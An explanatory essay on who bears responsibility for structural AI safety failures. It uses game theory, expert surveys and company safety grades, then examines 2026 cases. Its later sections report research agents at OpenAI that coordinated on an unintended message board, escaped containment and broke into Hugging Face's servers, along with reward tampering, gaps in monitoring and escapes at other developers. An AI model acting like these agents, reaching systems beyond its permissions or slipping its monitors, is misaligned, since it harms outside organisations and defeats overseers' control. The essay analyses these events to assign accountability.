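# Individual and collective responsibility for structural AI safety failures

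## What is a structural safety failure, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

In artificial intelligence (AI) development, a structural failure is a safety failure caused by lasting arrangements, such as incentives, procedures or market conditions, rather than by one mistaken act. If an engineer misreads a test result and this leads a company to release a dangerous model, that is a mistake. But if the company gives its testers three days to do three weeks' work at every release, someone will eventually misread another result, and dismissing the engineer will do little to prevent it.

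The companies at issue are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American makers of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Their competitors include xAI and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China. Most of the safety rules these companies follow are their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy on which risks the company tests for and what protections it will then apply. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reprints grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which in summer 2025 gave none of the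 seven companies named above higher than a D for readiness to handle extreme risks.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, people usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, for example by faking a video of a politician. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, and therefore on remedies for that step, such as better engineers or punishment for the culprit. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which considers the incentives and conditions under which people build and use a technology.

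Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped widen the First World War.

AI may change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, better tracking of missile submarines may lead a nuclear power to doubt that it could strike back, and so to consider striking early. The situation may also change how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. By their account, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared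 that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. If a more cautious engineer had faced the same demonstration deadline, with the same job at stake, the brake might well have been switched off anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. However, the assumption has to be checked case by case. Their account of the Uber crash doesn't rule out that one stubborn engineer could have prevented it.

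A failure with a structural cause can also have causes of the other two kinds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum essay written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it counts the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. One reader objected that "accident" was too kind a word because the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety.

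Calling a failure "structural" can also understate blame. Commenting on another forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. A failure can meet the definition and still be someone's fault, because people set the deadlines and approve the release procedures, and they can be held responsible for those decisions.

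Later surveys still divide the risks into three categories, but the third has changed. For Bengio and colleagues it is "systemic risks", such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Grey and Segerie also have a systemic category, but they list competitive pressure and coordination failures separately, as amplifiers that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. These amplifiers matter most for deciding who should repair a failure.

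### Structure inside a company and structure among companies

The Uber engineers were under pressure from both inside the company and the market. Inside the company, they feared for their jobs, and the chief executive could have eased that fear by promising that nobody's job depended on the next demonstration. They also worried about looking worse than rival cars, and no promise from Uber could have removed that competition.

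An internal failure is a structural failure caused by problems within one organisation, such as weak monitoring or a rushed review. A competitive failure is a structural failure caused by the relations among developers, which give each a reason to go on even if all would prefer to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes much the same distinction, treating organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways to catastrophe that can interact.

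Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea about changing one agent applies both within a company and between companies. In an internal failure, replacing one employee leaves the risk about the same, but changing how the company works can lower it. In a competitive failure, even reforming a company may leave the risk about the same, because its rivals carry on as before. Real cases mix the two kinds of failure. At Uber, for example, the self-driving unit's poor market prospects put pressure on its engineers through the chief executive's plans for the unit, and management can pass such pressure on to staff or absorb some of it.

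### Looking back and looking forward

"Responsible" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having the task of fixing or preventing a problem, whether or not one is to blame for it.

Suppose a lorry spills gravel on a road at night because the driver never fastened the tailgate. The driver is to blame, but may be fifty miles away before anyone notices. The local highways department has a crew, a sweeper and the authority to close the road. It has done nothing wrong, but clearing the gravel is still its job. If it hears of the spill and does nothing, and a motorcyclist skids on the gravel the next morning, it shares the blame for the accident.

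The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) discusses the philosopher Robert Goodin's general point that whoever caused a harm may not be the one now able to remedy it. Causing the harm still matters, though. Tracy Isaacs, a philosopher also discussed there, holds that agents who had a part in a harm and benefit from it have a larger share of the task of relieving it.

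People can be held responsible for a past failure in more than one way. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) distinguishes blame from accountability, the obligation to explain oneself, and from liability, the obligation to repair or compensate. Blame requires that the person had control over what happened, while accountability requires only a reasonable suspicion that they did. If someone slaps a stranger, the stranger may fairly demand an explanation. "I had a seizure" may fully answer the charge of blame, but it would still be right for the person who had the seizure to call a doctor. By the same reasoning, the public can demand an explanation from an AI company before anyone knows whether it was at fault.

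To explain forward-looking responsibility, van de Poel and Sand borrow Goodin's account of what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. The responsible party must satisfy itself that some process will bring the result about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it when it does not. A party that does all of this has met its responsibility even if, through no fault of its own, the result does not come about. A developer that never checked whether its models cause harm has not met its responsibility, even if they have caused none.

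### The problem of many hands

Blame is hardest to place in large organisations. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates and updates her argument. Software involves many hands at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions; separate teams write separate parts, often on top of other people's code; the finished program depends on other programs; and it runs on hardware that may itself be at fault.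 Machine learning adds a longer chain, in which different people frame the task and gather the data, choose and train a model, decide which version performs best, and monitor it in use. Many products also start from a model that many people at another company trained. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm back through such models as a solvable technical problem.

A standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes that investigators found: software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to the first accident reports. Patients might have survived any one of these without the others. The investigators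 found it hard to blame any single person.

People can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person, it clears each of the others too, and then no one is responsible for something that people plainly did. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. Each can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned anyway, yet most people would hold all three responsible. Thompson's solution is to count an act as a cause if it would have been needed had no other sufficient act been present. The same reasoning applies to a developer that says a rival will build a dangerous system if it does not. That may be a sound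 prediction about what restraint would achieve, but it does not excuse building the system.

Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. There may be nobody who is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people are responsible for skipping the usual precautions at the well. But the individual faults often add up to less than the harm, so Thompson turns from past outcomes to the design of the organisation. After a failure, investigators separate the structural defects from the personal errors. The organisation then names particular people to monitor its structure and have it changed, so that everyone knows whom to question if it fails again. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge. Thompson admits that the two conflict, since the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation.

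This remedy needs someone with the authority to appoint the overseers. Inside a company, that is the board. No board has authority over all the frontier developers, so for competitive failures no one is obviously responsible for the forward-looking task. Philosophers have separate theories about what the members of an unorganised group owe in that case.

### Two games between developers

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others, so that party doesn't factor it into its decisions. If a developer releases a model after little testing and criminals use it to break into hospital computers, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the cost. Externalities are a common cause of collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

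Two tables show how this can happen and how much the outcome depends on the payoffs. Developers A and B each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or go fast. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better. Suppose that each gets 3 if both are careful, and that going fast raises a developer's own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2, which is the externality.

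| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A does better by going fast (4 against 3). If B goes fast, A again does better by going fast (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom gains by informing on the other. Trust does not help, because A gains by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. Changing the payoffs does help. If any developer that goes fast loses 2, through a fine for example, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0).

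Now suppose we swap the 3 and the 4. This might be the case if customers pay more for AI when they trust the whole industry, so that a developer loses more by damaging that trust than it gains from a head start.

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name refers to hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too (4 against 3). If B goes fast, A prefers to go fast (2 against 1). Either pattern can last, and which one the developers fall into depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is worth more when *p* is above one half. A stag hunt may therefore not require fines, because believable evidence that the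 other side is being careful, such as inspections that each can trust, could be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would not change A's choice, because going fast is worth exactly 1 more at every value of *p*.

The tables leave out much that formal models of the AI race include, such as more than two companies and uncertainty about who is ahead. They also leave out outsiders such as the hospitals, who could face more risk than they would accept even if both developers chose what they call careful and were content with it.

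It is hard to tell from a developer's public statements which game it is in. In both tables, A would rather have everyone careful than everyone fast, so a company can sincerely say it wishes the whole industry would slow down and still intend to go fast if the others slowed down. Only a company in the other game could sincerely say that it would stay careful once it was sure its rivals would too, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same thing.

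## How can one tell whether a single developer could repair a failure?

Who caused a failure and who can repair it are separate questions. The answer to each can be one developer or several, so there are four combinations.

In the simplest case, one company causes a failure and can repair it. For example, if its managers skip safety reviews to meet launch dates, they can stop doing so. But a developer can also do something alone that it cannot undo. If it publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the learned numbers that make the model work), anyone who copies them can run the model, so deleting the original afterward achieves little.

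Several developers may together cause a failure that any one of them could repair. For example, they might all build on the same free software library without paying for its upkeep, and attackers might find a security flaw in it. Any one of the companies could lend two engineers for a week and fix the flaw for everyone. But a single developer can't end a race in which developers push each other to release models faster than anyone can test them, because if one slows down, the others carry on.

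A single developer can sometimes repair a failure that competition helped cause. Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake partly for fear that their cars would look worse than rivals' cars, but Uber could have ordered them to switch it back on.

### Whom experts hold responsible

Expert surveys can easily conflate the two questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

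Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had the same on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had scores of 2 or 3.

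One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which racing leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. Others were failures of the systems themselves, such as unreliability or the pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. The experts scored both developers and governments highly on almost every risk, so the overall pattern gives little support for assigning system failures to developers and competition to governments. However, the experts agreed about developers most often on system safety and misuse.

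The experts' written comments differ more. On unreliable systems, one expert held that the business deploying a model is primarily responsible for choosing a suitable use, and that developers should say how reliable their models are but do not. On competition, one expert predicted that firms would release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable. Another thought a little coordination within the industry could ease the race, but was less sure about competition between countries. On systems with conflicting goals, one expert thought only governance actors could defuse races efficiently. These are selected comments, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't show how many people shared it.

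The scores cannot show who could repair a failure. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of the duty to take the lead, the skills and resources to act, and causal contribution to the harm. They acknowledge that they did not ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. They also asked about developers as a class, which could score 5 whether every developer could solve the problem alone or none could.

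The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by 2030 if current practices continued. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. Experts may consider the risk from competition unusually easy to reduce, or the estimate may have fallen so far only because it started high. The researchers say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they did not ask which measures would work. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that competition may make laws and treaties necessary, but he inferred this from the incentives, not from the experts' answers.

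The survey's sample may also be unrepresentative. Only 9 of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The survey is still good evidence of what many specialists expect of developers and governments. But much of the disagreement about responsibility is about values, as the researchers point out, and asking more experts would not resolve it.

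### Four questions to ask about a failure

Four questions help determine whether one developer could repair a particular failure. They are an analytic aid, not an established procedure, and their answers sometimes conflict.

To tell whether a single developer could repair a failure, one can ask whether the danger would fall if that developer alone changed. The answer depends partly on how rivals would respond. They might copy a successful safety method, but if the developer slowed down, they might take its customers and become more reckless.

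A unilateral repair is a change that one developer can make and keep up whatever its rivals do, so one test is whether the developer could stay in business if it alone made the change. A company could probably survive spending 1% of its computing power on monitoring its models, but if it delayed every model by a year, it might lose so many customers and investors that it had to abandon the policy.

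One test is to compare developers under the same competitive pressure. If one already takes a safety measure that another says it cannot afford, pressure does not fully explain why the other doesn't take it. The comparison is less reliable the more the companies differ. For example, a firm with large profits from other businesses can afford measures that a start-up cannot.

Safety may depend on everyone's total effort, on the weakest member of the group, or on the best. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in a 1983 paper on public goods, which benefit everyone once somebody provides them. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall, so everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch. He also imagined several batteries firing at a single incoming missile,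 where one hit saves the city, so only the best shot matters.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less when it depends on the weakest contribution, and more when it depends on the best. The owner of the lowest stretch of a flood wall cannot rely on the neighbours' higher stretches, and must build to stay dry. In the missile case, where the best contribution counts, everyone is tempted to leave the job to someone else. However, the wall's owner builds to avoid being flooded, and a developer whose accidents mostly harm outsiders has less reason to improve its own safety measures.

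All three patterns occur in AI. Accident risks at separate companies roughly add up. Research can follow the best-shot pattern, because a team that discovers a reliable way to test models can publish it for everyone. Misuse often depends on the weakest member, since a person who wants help with a weapon can try other developers' models if one refuses. AI Safety Fundamentals, which offers courses on the subject, says more generally that harmful decisions by a few influential actors, or even by one with good intentions, may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

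FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Costs for four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. For two of them, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while the other two could each be jailbroken for under $300. If all four models would be about equally useful to an attacker, making the best-protected one ten times harder to break would do little to protect the public. It would help more if only that model had the ability the attacker needed.

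### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers each risk causing a major accident in a given year, and that the risks are independent. Developers A and B are careful and have a 1% risk each. Developer C is careless and has a 10% risk. The chance that the year passes without an accident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.882, so the chance of at least one accident is about 11.8%.

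| Case | A | B | C | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A eliminates its risk | 0% | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| C becomes as careful as A and B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| A eliminates its risk, but C becomes more careless | 0% | 1% | 12% | 12.9% |

Even if A cut its own risk to zero, most of the danger would remain, so A is right if it says "no single developer can fix this". The same claim from C would be wrong for most practical purposes, because C could remove about three quarters of the joint risk alone. Reducing the remaining 3% risk would still take work from all three.

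The last row accounts for rivals' reactions. Suppose A's precautions delay its products and C rushes to win over A's customers, which raises C's risk to 12%. The joint risk is then higher than it was before A took precautions. A's whole contribution is lost once C's risk passes 10.9%. C's reaction could also lower the joint risk, if C adopted A's methods and became safer.

Whether a single developer could repair a failure depends on how the risk is spread as well as on its total. If each of the three developers had a risk of 4%, the joint risk would be 11.5%, almost the same as at the start, but a developer that eliminated its own risk would reduce the joint risk only to 7.8%.

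The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose that A and B have accidents only in years when C has one too. The joint risk is then C's 10%, and A's improvement does not change it, just as raising one stretch of the sea wall does not help while another stretch is lower.

### How much do developers differ?

Nobody has measured such probabilities for real developers, but their safety practices can be compared. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to early June. The table shows each company's grades overall and in three of the six areas. Zhipu AI now appears as Z.ai.

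| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Anthropic and xAI are both American companies selling general-purpose models, yet the graders gave one a B for governance and the other an F. A company's rank can also rise or fall quickly. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

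The recommendations are more informative than the grades because they identify problems that a company could fix without a competitor's agreement. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connected a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. The reviewers advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Competition may explain why executives want the final decision on a release, but it does not prevent a board from specifying in writing who can stop one.

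The grades are limited evidence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and it let each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return its questionnaire, so some of their low marks may reflect the lack of a response as much as bad practice. The companies also differ in wealth and answer to different governments, so comparing Anthropic with xAI is better evidence about competitive pressure than comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek. The reviewers graded practices and disclosures, not the probability of an accident.

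FAR.AI's figures are useful here because they come from attacks on the models themselves. The four models it tested compete in much the same market, yet some of their developers had built far stronger safeguards than others. So at least some of the weakness must have causes other than competition.

The column for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping extremely capable AI under control, is harder to interpret because no developer scored above a D+. Competition may be holding them all back, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to control such AI, or that the graders set a very high standard. Comparing developers cannot distinguish between these explanations when all of them do badly.

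### Five practices

Testing before release is mostly up to each developer. A company that finds and fixes a dangerous fault in its own model reduces the danger even if its rivals don't test theirs. Testing costs money and may delay a release by some weeks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored a C+ for risk assessment while remaining competitive. Those grades don't prove that their tests are good enough, but they make it hard for a company with similar resources to argue that it can't afford to do as much.

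Two parts of testing are harder for a developer to handle alone. A developer can test its safeguards against misuse thoroughly and still see attackers switch to a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a good result may be a poor guide to what a model will do after release. Every developer has this second problem, but solving it may not take all of them, since one research team with a better test could help the whole industry.

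Monitoring the models it uses in-house is the clearest example of a repair that a developer could make alone. Developers use their own models for programming and research, often before releasing them, and a model that misbehaves there can do damage that customers never see. The developer controls the computers, the staff and the model's permissions. Monitoring uses computing power and may annoy researchers, but it need not delay a product by much. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff wide access to a model. Competition could still tempt a company to skip the assessment, since researchers who get a new model sooner may work faster, but the company can withstand that pressure.

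Protecting model weights against states is harder to classify. A developer can do a lot on its own to stop ordinary thieves. To keep out a determined intelligence service, it may have to isolate its computers and vet its staff, which slows research, and it may need threat information that only governments have. Saeri and colleagues use weight security as an example of a measure that places a heavy burden on one developer while most of the benefit goes to society.

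Whether better security at one company reduces the danger also depends on who else has a comparable model. If five companies have one, a spy will try the least guarded, so excellent security at the other four may achieve little. If one company is far ahead, its weights are the main target and its own defences matter most. The same company could therefore be unable to repair the problem one year and able to the next, without having changed its security.

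**Sharing incident reports** can begin with one developer. If a company publishes how its model got around a safeguard, others can check for the same fault even if they publish nothing themselves. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information among the most effective measures. The survey collected opinions and did not test how well the measures work.

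Such reports become more useful as more companies contribute, because a fault that looks like a one-off at one company may turn out to have occurred at six. But the company that publishes a report bears the embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rivals get much of the benefit. So one developer can start publishing reports, but it cannot create a full record alone. In the safety index, companies' grades for information sharing range from B+ to D-, but only one of the ten indicators in that area concerns the reporting of serious incidents, so the grades are weak evidence about this practice.

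**Speed of development** comes closest to a purely competitive failure. A developer that slows down may well make its own models safer, but it loses sales and influence to companies that do not. The leading companies differ much less here. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, and some cited what competitors might do. This similarity is evidence of competitive pressure but does not prove it, since all four may simply have preferred to keep going.

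A developer's position in the race matters too. If a company in fifth place slows down, the most advanced models will probably arrive at about the same time anyway. The leader may be able to delay them by slowing down, but only until the next company catches up. If the leader is three months ahead and its rivals keep to their own schedules, it can delay these models by about three months.

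## Which failures have been one developer's own to repair?

A developer can monitor its own models without asking anyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, and models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then published a long account of what had gone wrong, including several warnings it had missed.

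### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, which run programs and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI meant many of them to work alone and without internet access. One agent lacked a file it needed for its task, so it left a note on an internal server asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

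In July the company ran a cybersecurity evaluation, which tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in this test set up a similar message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Without any person telling them to, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

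OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice. The table combines that account with the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
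| 27 June | An alert led responders to a security test whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control | They replaced the server and tightened access, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert led responders to the same kind of test | They stopped the tests, and the next day linked them to the break-in of 11–13 July |

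Some OpenAI staff had seen the message board about eight weeks before anyone connected it with Hugging Face, so it is only partly true that the company discovered the board after the break-in. On 27 June, the responders knew what the agents were using it for. But when the server failed a week later, the leaders of the response treated the failure as a security fault in one piece of software and repaired that fault.

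OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these security tests. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misconduct. They already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, it had improved its monitoring methods with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would have worked.

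The testers had left some protections off on purpose, because they couldn't measure how dangerous the model was if it refused dangerous tasks. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks the model's answers, but not to go without a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm.

The test made matters worse because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task and a lot of time tended to try increasingly improper methods. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by tampering with their surroundings, which OpenAI noticed only in retrospect. A developer chooses its own tests and rewards, so it can remove impossible tasks or reward a model for reporting that it is stuck.

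It isn't clear that anybody broke a rule. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards during development only for a model that had reached the "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August, almost a month after the break-in, OpenAI judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. If the model behind the break-in had not reached that level, OpenAI could have followed its framework fully and still had the accident.

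News reports called the agents "rogue". Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to such language because it presents a gap in human judgment as a machine's act, and so hides the people and institutions who can be held to account. Singhal would assign responsibility according to each party's knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The staff on call in June had the knowledge, though it is unclear how much authority they had, and the leaders had the authority but lacked the knowledge. By Singhal's standard, much of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever designed the procedure for passing warnings from staff to leaders, and on the executives who relied on it.

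Outsiders have checked only part of this story. OpenAI invited two groups to investigate: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the missed warnings of May and June. Those warnings matter most to the question of responsibility, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

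### Two pauses and a list of repairs

OpenAI's first response was to stop work. It shut down the model behind the break-in and suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute programs or reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

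The company then extended its monitors to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. After a serious alert, staff on call are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when somebody had to make a case for stopping the test.

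These repairs did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The emergency stop also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

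OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing another problem. Over the summer, agents it had sent to search federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, though they apparently obtained nothing secret. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to have to pause again.

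The second escape weakens any claim that the August repairs were enough. But OpenAI halted all comparable work within about a week of that escape, whereas in June it had let the test continue. It also replaced the parts that had failed. By the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without a live internet connection. A central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and models had to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

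The next table sets each repair beside the lapse that prompted it. The last column gives what OpenAI needs from anyone outside the company.

| Repair | Lapse | Needed from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors on all tool-using training and tests of advanced models | Security tests ran unmonitored | Nothing |
| No live internet in frontier training | Agents reached the internet in May, July and September | Nothing |
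| Clear rules on who must raise an alarm and who can stop a run | Warnings did not reach the right leaders | Nothing |
| A central halt | The emergency stop failed in September | Nothing |
| Safety cases and staged reviews | Work went ahead on untested assumptions | Independent checking, if the public is to rely on them |

OpenAI needed a supplier's help with one repair. Its agents had exploited faults in JFrog's software, which only JFrog could correct for all its customers. But OpenAI could remove the software from its research systems without waiting for that correction, and it did. None of the repairs needed a competitor's agreement.

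Safety cases are the least finished of these repairs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A company that writes and approves its own safety case can also repeat its blind spots, as September showed. An outside assessor could help with that, and OpenAI can hire one whether or not its rivals do.

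OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, and reports that the repairs caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These are its own claims, and a company has some reason to stress the burden of safety work. Still, OpenAI kept up the repairs for months and released new models in the same period. It could monitor its own servers whether or not its rivals slowed down too.

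### Escapes at Anthropic

After OpenAI lost control of a model during a test and the break-in became public, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own records and reported that their models had also escaped from test environments. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints an open letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders cited these reports and asked the companies to pause. In some cases the models had reached the systems of real organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

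eWeek concluded that the risk was systemic across the industry. In one sense that is plainly right, since at least three companies had the same kind of accident. But a fault that every company has is not necessarily one that they must repair together. If three neighbours all leave their back doors unlocked, the street has a burglary problem, and each of them can still lock a door tonight. Anthropic decides how well to isolate its test computers and how closely to watch them, and better isolation would give OpenAI very little advantage over it.

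These short accounts show that Anthropic's escapes happened but not which procedures allowed them, so we can't judge them in as much detail as the OpenAI case. There is better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring in general. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims it had not intended). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

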